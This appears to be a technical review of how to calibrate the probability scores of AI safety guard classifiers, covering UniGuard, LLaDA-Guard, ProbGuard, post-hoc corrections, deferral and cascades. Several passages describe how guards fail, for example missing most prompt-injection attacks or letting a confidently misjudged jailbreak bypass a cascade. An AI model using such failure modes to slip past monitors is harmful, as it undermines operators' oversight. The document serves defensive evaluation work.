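Neither label smoothing nor focal loss is lowest at the true probability. If 90% of messages of a certain kind are unsafe, the ordinary loss is lowest when the guard gives them a p(unsafe) of 0.90, but label smoothing with α = 0.1 is lowest at 0.86 and focal loss with γ = 2 at 0.69. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains that focal loss can still help because it makes a model underconfident on its training data. Models are right less often on new data, so the lower confidence is closer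 to their accuracy there.

*ACLS* (2023) lists the need for extra held-out data to fit a temperature as a drawback of post-hoc methods, but developers also need held-out data to choose α or γ well.

### Comparison with a fitted temperature

Müller and colleagues compared label smoothing with temperature scaling on test data similar to the training data. The table shows ECE in percentage points.

| Task | No correction | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
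|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 100 classes | 15.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Photographs, ImageNet | 7.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| English–German translation | 5.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Temperature scaling did slightly better every time. Horowitz and Gal (2026), in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration*, found something similar when they trained image classifiers with eight different losses, including these two. The gap in ECE between the best and worst loss was 2.2 to 6.3 points, depending on the dataset and model, but only 0.5 to 1.1 points after they fitted a temperature to each classifier.

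One of the eight losses, proposed in the same paper, adds a penalty when the model represents two examples similarly but gives them different predictions. With one image model, its negative log-likelihood after temperature scaling was still about 6% lower than that of the best alternative on two datasets. Temperature scaling can't produce this kind of gain because it rescales every prediction by the same factor. The gain might be small for guards, since the method improved on ordinary training by only 0.4% to 1.3% on text and tabular data.

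Training can have a larger advantage when the test data is unfamiliar. Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, trained RoBERTa, an early language model, to choose the most plausible continuation of a short description. Its ECE was 1.8 on examples similar to its training data and 11.9 on HellaSWAG, a much harder set. The temperature fitted on the similar examples was 1.10, but HellaSWAG needed 2.77, so the fitted temperature lowered the HellaSWAG ECE only to 11.2. Label smoothing during training lowered it to 2.1.

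However, label smoothing also raised RoBERTa's ECE on the familiar examples from 1.8 to 8.8. Across two models and three unfamiliar datasets, it beat the borrowed temperature in only three of six cases. Smoothing lowers confidence on all inputs, so it helps most when the new data is much harder.

### How UniGuard learns from several versions of a case

Guards face unfamiliar data when the format changes. For example, a user may ask for private data in a prompt, or an agent may leak it in a tool call halfway through its record. *UniGuard*, published in October 2026, reports that Qwen3Guard 0.6B had an ECE between 2.1 and 9.3 on eight public tests of prompts and responses, but between 39.5 and 49.2 on three benchmarks with unseen formats.

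(The low figures may be flattering. Lek and colleagues measured 15.5 on ToxicChat for the same guard, against 6.3 here. They used its strict mode, which may explain part of the difference.)

The five other public guards in the study also had an ECE above 30 on at least one of the three benchmarks. One of them, AgentDoG, had an ECE of 33.6 on agents' records, even though it was built for them.

To train on more formats, the researchers took 1,000 labelled cases, a mix of clear and difficult ones, from four public safety datasets. They kept the original prompts and responses. A language model with its refusals removed then rewrote each case as a conversation, as records of a single agent using tools, and as records of several agents working together. This produced about 8,500 examples. Each version keeps the label of its original case, which is correct only if the rewriting preserved what made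 the case safe or unsafe.

UniGuard starts from Qwen3Guard 0.6B, and training updates all its weights. Instead of reading a verdict token, an added layer takes a weighted average of the model's internal representations of all the tokens and converts it into p(unsafe). The loss has three parts:

loss = L_class + 0.3 × L_contrast + L_cal

L_class is the ordinary negative log-likelihood of the correct label. L_contrast, the contrastive loss, makes the guard represent versions of the same case similarly. Each training batch contains two versions of each of 16 cases. For each version, the contrastive loss is

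L_contrast = −ln [exp(s_partner / 0.07) / Σ exp(s_j / 0.07)]

where s_j is the similarity between its representation and that of another example j in the batch, and s_partner is its similarity to the other version of the same case. The loss falls when the two versions are more similar to each other than to the other cases.

L_cal is the calibration loss, averaged over the batch:

L_cal = 0.2 × max(0, c − t − 0.05)² + 0.1 × max(0, t − c − 0.05)²

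Here c is the guard's confidence in one version, and t is the probability it gives to the correct label on the other version. The first term penalizes overconfidence and the second underconfidence, and neither applies to gaps of up to 0.05. If the guard has a confidence of 0.97 on a prompt but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.60 on the matching agent record, the penalty is 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.020. With the two numbers swapped, it would be 0.010. The penalty for overconfidence is twice as large because an operator can send uncertain cases to a reviewer, whereas a confident mistake goes through without review.

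The target t depends on the correct label as well as on agreement between versions. If the guard labels both versions of a jailbreak "safe" with 0.95 confidence, t is 0.05 and the penalty is large. The method therefore needs labelled cases, but not labelled examples in every format.

The calibration loss is fairly weak with these weights. When the guard's label is right, raising c by a small amount lowers L_class by at least that amount but raises L_cal by at most 0.38 times as much. The calibration loss can therefore slow the growth of confidence in a correct label but not reverse it, so the size of its effect is surprising.

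### Results on unseen formats

ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, laid out differently from the training records. PolicyGuardBench pairs agents' records with a policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with one. UniGuard's main training data contains no such policies. The table compares the calibration loss with three corrections applied after training. The first three columns of figures and the average show ECE in points.

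| Method | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench | Average ECE | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 26.4 | 38.1 | 25.4 | 30.0 | 69.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 22.4 | 20.7 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 68.5 |
| Contextual calibration | 17.6 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 15.3 | 68.5 |
| Thermometer | 9.1 | 12.6 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 68.6 |
| Calibration loss | 7.9 | 10.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 68.7 |

The calibration loss gave the lowest ECE on all three benchmarks, with nearly the same F1. It also accounts for most of UniGuard's improvement over the original Qwen3Guard, whose average ECE was 43.4. Training on the new formats without the calibration loss lowered this to 30.0, and adding the loss lowered it further to 7.9. On familiar prompts and responses, average ECE was about 6.5 both before and after training.

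Removing the contrastive loss left average ECE at 8.4 but lowered F1 from 68.7 to 48.2. With neither added loss, F1 was 55.7, so the calibration loss seems to have made the guard less accurate unless it was combined with the contrastive loss.

### Would a temperature fitted on the right format do as well?

The comparison puts temperature scaling at a disadvantage, because the researchers fitted the temperature on examples held out from UniGuard's own training data, not on the three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues similarly took their temperature from XSTest. The study therefore doesn't show that training beats a temperature fitted on labels from the target format. For a fair test, a researcher could label 100 ATBench records, fit a temperature on them, and compare the ECE on the remaining records with the 7.9 obtained with the calibration loss.

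A single temperature also applies the same correction to every format, although a guard may need hardly any correction on prompts and a large one on agents' records. Operators normally know which format an input has, so with some labels for each format, they could fit separate temperatures for prompts, conversations and records without retraining the guard.

Thermometer's result suggests that much of the benefit comes from the varied training data rather than from changing the guard's weights. Thermometer, which predicts a temperature from the guard's internal representations, was trained on the same rewritten cases and reduced ECE by about nine tenths as much as the calibration loss did. The 2.3-point difference between the two methods could be chance, since *UniGuard* gives only one figure per method.

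Training has a practical advantage for an operator who expects new formats and has no labels for them. UniGuard was reasonably well calibrated on all three benchmarks without any examples from them. Its training data included other agents' records, though, so a completely new format could be harder.

### Does the calibration loss improve deferral?

The researchers also tested deferral. They chose the confidence threshold on held-out training cases so that the guard decided at least 80% of them. The table shows the results of applying the same threshold to the unseen formats.

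| Benchmark | Decided without the loss | F1 on those | Decided with the loss | F1 on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34% | 87.5 | 73% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 42% | 79.9 | 78% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 41% | 85.4 | 76% | 82.3 |

With the calibration loss, the guard decided close to the intended 80% of cases. Without it, more than half would have gone to reviewers, which could overwhelm a small team. But the guard trained without the loss was more accurate on the cases it did decide, partly because it decided only the easier ones.

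An operator could correct the workload without retraining by lowering the threshold until the guard decides about 80% of live traffic. This takes no labels, because the operator only has to count the messages that exceed the threshold. The calibration loss improves deferral beyond that only if it makes confidence better at separating right decisions from wrong ones. The study doesn't test this, which would require comparing the two guards' F1 when both decide the same share of cases.

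### LLaDA-Guard

The guard that Lek and colleagues built in September 2026 has no separate calibration loss. LLaDA-Guard instead calculates its score differently. A conventional guard reads the text and predicts a label, whereas LLaDA-Guard measures how probable the text is under each label:

log-odds of "unsafe" = ln p(text | unsafe) − ln p(text | safe)

LLaDA-Guard uses a masked diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. To score a prompt, it takes these steps:

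1. Place the label "unsafe" next to the prompt and hide 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the hidden tokens, then scale the sum up to the length of the prompt.
3. Do the same with the label "safe".
4. Repeat with different hidden tokens, three times per label, and average the results.
5. Subtract the "safe" result from the "unsafe" one.

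Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and three are hidden. Their log-probabilities add up to −4.0 with the label "unsafe" and −4.3 with "safe". Multiplying the difference of 0.3 by 20/3 gives log-odds of 2.0, or a p(unsafe) of 0.88. A small difference on a few tokens has a large effect on the score, so the guard averages several attempts. Using more than one attempt lowered the ECE on validation data.

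For responses, LLaDA-Guard hides only tokens in the response and keeps the prompt visible, which seems to make it judge the response itself. In Lek and colleagues' test, LLaDA-Guard labelled safe responses unsafe 6 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe, compared with 42 points for Qwen3Guard.

The conversion to a probability assumes that half of all texts are unsafe. An operator with mostly harmless traffic would so have reason to correct the scores for the actual share of unsafe texts, as with any guard calibrated on balanced data.

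LLaDA-Guard's average ECE over seven datasets was 8.75, the lowest in the comparison, followed by Llama Guard 3 at 9.5. It also had the lowest Brier score and negative log-likelihood, so a few extreme mistakes do not undermine the result. However, it had the lowest ECE on only one dataset, XSTest responses. Its ECE was still 16.0 on the OpenAI dataset and 15.1 on the harmless prompts in PHTest.

Lek and colleagues applied no post-hoc correction to the other guards. In Liu and colleagues' tests on WildGuardMix prompts, a temperature fitted on 100 matching examples lowered Llama Guard 3's ECE by 4.1 points. Llama Guard 3's ECE is only 0.8 points higher than LLaDA-Guard's in Lek and colleagues' tests, so a corrected Llama Guard 3 might match LLaDA-Guard's calibration. Its average F1 would still be lower, at 78.1 compared with 84.9, because a temperature can't change its labels. WildGuard's F1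 of 84.8 is almost the same as LLaDA-Guard's, and its ECE is 10.9.

### ProbGuard

In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to estimate the risk of a response while another language model is still writing it. After the first few tokens, nobody can know whether the full response will be unsafe, so the researchers generated 16 continuations of each partial response in the training data and had a judge model label each one. The training target is the fraction labelled unsafe, such as 0.25 for four of the 16, instead of a hard label. ProbGuard reads the prompt and the 50 most probable tokens at each step of the response, with their probabilities.

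After ten tokens, ProbGuard's ECE averaged 3.7 points over nine combinations of models and datasets, compared with 13.1 for the best existing guard. But Huang and colleagues measured ECE against their own judge's estimates rather than human labels, and the same judge had supplied the training targets. Also, most of the other guards were designed to assess existing text, not to predict how it will continue.

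The soft targets may improve calibration more than the extra probabilities do. A version that read only the written tokens had a lower ECE for two of the three protected models. If this holds for ordinary guards, training them on estimated probabilities could improve their calibration without access to another model's scores.

### What these guards cost to adopt

| Guard | Training data | Extra requirements in use |
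|---|---|---|
| UniGuard 0.6B | 1,000 labelled cases, plus a model to rewrite them | None |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 40,000 labelled examples | Six scoring runs per text instead of one |
| ProbGuard 8B | 3,000 harmful prompts, 16 continuations for each partial response, and a judge model | Token probabilities from the protected model |

As with other guards, the computation for training is a small part of the cost. Training LLaDA-Guard took 6 hours and 45 minutes on one H100 processor, or $27 at $4 an hour. UniGuard's training set has only about six million tokens. ProbGuard's data takes more work, because even one partial response per prompt requires 48,000 continuations for each protected model.

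An operator who switches to one of these guards gets different decisions, and has to test them again before relying on them. The guard may also follow a different policy. Adding examples with policies from PolicyGuardBench to UniGuard's training data raised F1 on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3, but barely changed it on the other two benchmarks. An operator with unusual rules would probably need to add their own labelled cases to the training data.

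LLaDA-Guard will probably use most of its computation after training, because it repeats the six runs for every message. Running them in parallel limits the delay but not the computation. An operator could save computation by using LLaDA-Guard only for messages on which a less demanding guard is uncertain, provided that guard is not too overconfident.

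## When is a post-hoc correction good enough to use?

A post-hoc correction is good enough when the guard returns usable probabilities, those probabilities differ between inputs, live messages resemble the data the correction was based on, and the operator can tolerate the remaining error. If any of these conditions fails, a correction that did well in published tests can be useless or harmful.

### Does the service return probabilities?

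Every correction described so far starts from a probability or a logit, both of which an operator running an open guard can read. Commercial services often return only a decision, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't apply to closed models whose logits are unavailable.

A general-purpose model used as a guard can state its confidence as a number in its answer. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared this stated confidence with token probabilities for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on nine safety datasets. The table shows average recall when the threshold allows false alarms on at most 1% of safe inputs.

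| Source of the score | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence caught no unsafe inputs on five of the nine datasets, even though the two scores mostly ranked inputs in a similar order. It failed because the model outputs only a few different numbers. If 5% of safe messages get the highest number, no threshold can flag just 1% of them.

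*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) proposes averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, to get finer-grained confidence scores. Suppose a model states a confidence of 90. It gave the first digit a 60% chance of being 9 and a 40% chance of being 8, and the second digit a 70% chance of being 0 and a 30% chance of being 5. The average first digit is 8.6 and the average second digit is 1.5, so the confidence becomes 87.5. The averaged scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or ordinary token probabilities did. However, the method needs the token probabilities of the digits, so it doesn't help with a service that returns only text.

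An operator with labels can also apply temperature scaling to stated probabilities, after converting them to log-odds. In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 as a detector of prompt injection, meaning text that tries to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. They fitted a temperature of 1.59 on 1,000 labelled examples. On 47,611 others, it lowered negative log-likelihood from 0.66 to 0.55 but raised ECE from 22.1 to 26.9 points. The two measures can disagree because negative log-likelihood penalizes a few extremely confident mistakes much more than ECE does.

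Studies also disagree about which source of confidence is better calibrated. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the better-calibrated source can change with the measurement method, even when the answers are the same. Stated confidence therefore seems adequate for roughly ranking cases for human review, but not for enforcing a strict limit on false alarms.

If a service returns only "allow" or "block", the operator can train a second model to estimate whether each decision is right. Faulkner and colleagues tested this on three open guards, hiding everything except their decisions. They trained the second model on labelled examples from 12 of 13 safety and security datasets, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each dataset. No version had an average ECE below 20.6 points.

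The second model was more useful for ranking. Qwen3Guard's decisions were right only 68% of the time on average, but the best ranking picked out about 36% of those decisions with an error rate of 10%. When the second model was given only a noisy numerical representation of each message, to protect privacy, it could pick out less than 2% at that error rate.

### Do the scores still differ between inputs?

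*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, published in July 2026, compares two guards that cover both images and text. ResponseGuard has two billion parameters and gives a score without generating text. A single temperature lowered its ECE from 4.3 to 1.5 points, though the lower figure may be too optimistic if the temperature was fitted on the test data. The other guard has three billion parameters and writes about 238 tokens for each verdict. Almost all its scores were zero or one, and it lost most of its recall under a strict limit on false alarms.

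Rescaling can't separate a harmful message from a harmless one if the guard model gave both the same score. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression calculate the new score from the old one alone, so the two scores will still be equal after the correction.

Suppose a guard sees 1,000 safe messages and 100 unsafe ones. It scores 50 of the safe messages and 80 of the unsafe ones as 1, and the rest as 0. An operator with labels could replace the score of 1 with 80/130, or 0.62, which is perfectly calibrated. Temperature scaling can't make this correction, because a probability of exactly 1 has infinite log-odds. But if the operator can accept only 10 false alarms, the corrected score doesn't help them choose which of the 130 messages to block, because all 130 still have the same score. Blocking a random fifth of them would stop 10 safe messages and 16 unsafe ones, so recall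 would fall from 80% to 16%.

Some ties come only from rounding. Software that stores probabilities as 32-bit numbers rounds p(unsafe) to 1 when the log-odds exceed about 17, so messages with log-odds of 18 and 25 get the same score. An operator who has the weights can recover their order by saving the logits instead.

The recovered ranking may still be poor, because written reasoning can make a guard nearly certain of its mistakes. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model partway through its reasoning and read the probability of each label. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, p(unsafe) rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on safety labels, and its recall at a 1% false-alarm rate was 40.0% without reasoning and 13.8% with it, even though reasoning made its labels more accurate overall.

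To improve the ranking, the operator has to change how the guard produces its score. The simplest option is to turn off the reasoning. Another is to change the instruction. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat at the 1% limit rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. They also averaged the scores from runs with and without reasoning, but tested this only on detecting false statements. On questions about Covid, recall was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% using the averaged scores.

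Sampling the reasoning several times would probably help less, because most messages would get the same score every time. In the ResponseGuard study, a new sample changed the reasoning guard's verdict on only 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images.

### Do live inputs resemble the data behind the correction?

Liu and colleagues tested three corrections on their jailbreak dataset. They fitted the temperatures on XSTest, which contains no jailbreaks. The table shows average ECE in percentage points, recalculated from the results for each guard.

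| Task | No correction | Temperature from XSTest | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts, six guards | 50.8 | 49.1 | 43.9 | 54.2 |
| Responses to them, nine guards | 20.3 | 18.1 | 24.6 | 17.9 |

Liu and colleagues print different averages for prompts: 54.0, 52.1, 43.3 and 57.3. All but the contextual calibration figure match the averages without WildGuard. For responses, they print 17.1 for temperature scaling instead of 18.1. They conclude that temperature scaling works best on responses, but with the corrected average, batch calibration is slightly better.

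Contextual calibration looks best on the prompt dataset, which probably contains only unsafe prompts, so its general shift towards "unsafe" is enough to lower the ECE. Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these prompts are safe, but the related set of HarmBench prompts contains no safe ones. The prompt results are therefore not evidence that contextual calibration makes probabilities more accurate on a mixture of jailbreaks and ordinary messages.

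The responses are a fairer test, because about 45% of the responses in a nearly identical dataset are unsafe. The borrowed temperature lowered ECE for the six guards that Liu and colleagues had found overconfident, and raised it for the three that were not. ECE fell from 20.8 to 8.8 for Llama Guard 3 and from 24.4 to 13.7 for Llama Guard 2, but by at most 2.7 points for the other four overconfident guards. Batch calibration assumes that half of the inputs are unsafe, which is probably close to true here, so its good average is no reason to expect the same on ordinary traffic.

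Lan and colleagues show that labels don't solve the problem if they come from different data. They fitted temperatures for two versions of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier for prompt injection, on 2,000 labelled examples. In the test data, 88% of the texts were attacks, many with instructions hidden in a document or web page. The larger version missed 93% of the attacks. The table shows its results, with ECE calculated from the probability of an attack. The last row is for a guard that gives every text a probability of one half.

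| Scores | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82.1 | 0.82 | 5.06 |
| Temperature from 2,000 labels | 57.1 | 0.44 | 1.10 |
| Always one half | 38.2 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Temperature scaling greatly improved all three measures, but the corrected scores were still worse than giving the same score to every input. The guard had given the attacks it missed an average probability of 1%. Scaling raised this to 29%, but no temperature could raise it above 50%. A higher temperature would have improved the results by bringing the scores closer to 50%, so the 2,000 examples probably included fewer missed attacks than the test data.

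Jev, a commercial model trained to give calibrated probabilities for decisions, was also poorly calibrated on the same data, with an ECE of 54.1. However, it ranked attacks better than Prompt Guard did.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen for a certain false-alarm rate on curated harmless prompts may give a very different rate on messages from real users. The share of unsafe messages can also change, which makes a correction for the old share wrong. An operator should therefore recheck a correction after a product launch, a change in users or a new type of attack.

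### How much error can the operator tolerate?

The best results for corrected guards come from *Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026), which covers 18 guards from four families on ten benchmarks. Before correction, their ECE ranged from 6 to 28 points. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, all of which need labels, brought it below 2.5 points in most cases.

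In a cascade, a small guard judges every message and passes the ones it is uncertain about to a larger guard. With the corrected scores, a cascade from a guard with two billion parameters to one with eight billion cost 55% less than using the larger guard alone, and its accuracy was within one percentage point of the larger guard's. If the larger guard costs four times as much per message, the small guard must have passed on about a fifth of the messages, for a total of 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.45 of the larger guard's cost.

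It is unclear how much of this saving came from calibration. As in Hu's human-review test, passing on the least confident fifth of messages gives the same result before and after temperature scaling. Platt scaling and isotonic regression can help more if a guard's "safe" labels are less reliable than its "unsafe" ones, because they can lower confidence in the "safe" labels more, so those messages go to the larger guard first.

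*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) gives more detail about a similar cascade for a different task, extracting camera settings from photo library searches. Isotonic regression on 22,500 labelled searches lowered ECE from 12 points to 3, while temperature scaling lowered it only to 8. The cascade cost 31% less than the larger model alone and had an F1 score of 91, compared with the larger model's 93.

Kotte attributes most of the benefit to calibration, but the measure of uncertainty, which uses the gap between the two most probable tokens, may explain more of the saving. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two searches ranked by uncertainty, so a threshold on the uncorrected uncertainty could have sent almost the same searches to the larger model.

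A cascade also depends on the larger model doing well on the cases it receives. In Kotte's test, the larger model did almost as well on the difficult searches it received (F1 of 92.8) as it did overall (93.2). Attacks on a guard may be different, because a jailbreak that fools the small guard could also fool a larger one from the same family. If the small guard confidently classifies the jailbreak as safe, the cascade never passes it to the larger guard.

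Lek and colleagues measured the share of inputs that a guard labels wrongly with more than 90% confidence. Although Qwen3Guard ranked inputs well on average, it made considerably more of these mistakes than LLaDA-Guard. This rate is more informative than ECE for an operator who sends reviewers only the cases below 90% confidence.

Deferral can also become too expensive to be useful. In Lan and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard had to send 92% of inputs to GPT-5.5 for the combined system to miss at most 1% of attacks. The system then blocked 41% of harmless inputs, partly because the researchers had set GPT-5.5's threshold very low to avoid misses. Temperature scaling did not change the share of inputs deferred or the share of harmless inputs blocked.

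How low the ECE needs to be depends on how the operator uses the score. If the operator passes on a fixed share of messages, only the ranking matters, so a large ECE does no harm. If the operator uses a fixed confidence threshold, the ECE needs to be lower, because the number of messages passed on can change sharply with the type of input, as it did for *UniGuard* without its calibration loss.

Probabilities need to be most accurate when their average is used to estimate the number of unsafe messages. Suppose 10,000 messages have an average p(unsafe) of 0.04, and the ECE calculated from p(unsafe) is 2.5 points. The true share of unsafe messages could then be anywhere from 1.5% to 6.5%, or 150 to 650 messages.

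### Comparison of the methods

The table covers corrections that leave the guard's weights unchanged. "Decisions" refers to labels at the usual threshold of 0.5. All the methods need the guard's scores, so the access column lists only what else they need.

| Method | Labels | Unlabelled data | Extra access | Main assumption | Can change decisions? | Tested on guards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
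| Temperature scaling | About 100 or more | None | None | Labelled examples resemble the traffic, and one factor suits all scores | No | Yes |
| Platt scaling | Probably somewhat more | None | None | As above, with the same share of unsafe examples | Yes | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | Many more | None | None | Labelled examples resemble the traffic, and higher scores mean higher risk | Yes | Yes |
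| Contextual calibration | None | None | Running the guard on a blank input | An unbiased guard would give a blank input 50% | Yes | Yes, with mixed results |
| Domain-context calibration | None | About 50 texts | Running the guard on random words | Any reaction to random words is bias | Yes | No |
| Batch calibration | None | A batch of messages | None | About half of the messages are unsafe | Yes | Yes, often harmful |
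| Base-rate correction | An older labelled set | Live messages, if the base rate is unknown | None | Only the share of unsafe messages has changed | Yes | No |
| DACA | None | A set of messages | A pretrained model's scores | The pretrained model is calibrated where the two agree | No | No |
| SupportCal | None | A set of messages | Scores from at least two pretrained models | As for DACA, and support from other models shows which disagreements to trust | No | No |
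| Thermometer | Many, from other tasks | Messages from the new task | The guard's internal representations | The new task resembles the earlier ones | No | Yes, on one guard |

For an operator with no labelled data, DACA and SupportCal are less risky than methods that can change decisions, but they still need testing on guard models.

### Checking a correction with a small audit

An operator who can label even a few hundred live messages can check whether a label-free correction helps. The messages should be a random sample of the traffic, labelled by people who know the operator's policy. At the roughly $1.90 per item that WildGuard's developers paid, 200 labels would cost about $380.

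ECE is too noisy for such a small sample, but the Brier score can compare the corrected and uncorrected scores on the same messages. Suppose a guard gives every label 98% confidence, and DACA lowers it to 88%. The correction improves the Brier score if the guard's accuracy is below 93%, the midpoint between the two. If 176 of 200 labels are right, the accuracy is 88%, with a plausible range of 83.5% to 92.5%. The whole range is below 93%, so the correction probably helps. If 88 of 100 are right, the range is about 82% to 94%, which extends above 93%, so it's unclear whether the correction helps.

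Real scores vary, so the operator would calculate the change in squared error for each message, then the average change and its standard error. The correction probably helps if the average improvement is more than twice the standard error. Repeating the calculation separately for "safe" and "unsafe" labels is worthwhile because a correction can improve one and worsen the other.

For contextual and batch calibration, the operator should also check the messages whose labels change. Suppose a correction would newly block 300 out of 10,000 messages. The operator labels a random 100 of those 300, because a random 100 of all 10,000 would include only about three whose labels changed. Two of the 100 turn out to be unsafe, so the share of unsafe messages among the 300 is probably below 7%. If a missed unsafe message is nine times as bad as a false alarm, blocking is worthwhile only when more than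 10% of the newly blocked messages are unsafe, so the operator should reject the correction.

Missed attacks are harder to audit because they may be rare among the messages that a guard labels safe. If the operator labels 300 of these messages and finds none unsafe, the true share of unsafe messages could still be as high as 1%. In a service with a million messages a day, that could mean nearly 10,000 missed unsafe messages. The operator can also test the guard on known jailbreaks, but should report those results separately because they don't show how common attacks are.

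In Liu and colleagues' test on WildGuardMix, a temperature fitted on 100 matching labels lowered the ECE of all three Llama Guards. An operator with 200 labelled messages could therefore also fit a temperature on 100 of them and use the other 100 to compare it with the label-free correction and the original scores. If no option is clearly better, the operator can keep the original scores and label more messages.

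If privacy rules prevent anyone from reading live messages, the operator can audit messages from staff or from users who agree to share them. These people may write fewer attacks than other users, so a good result would not show that the correction works on other users' messages.
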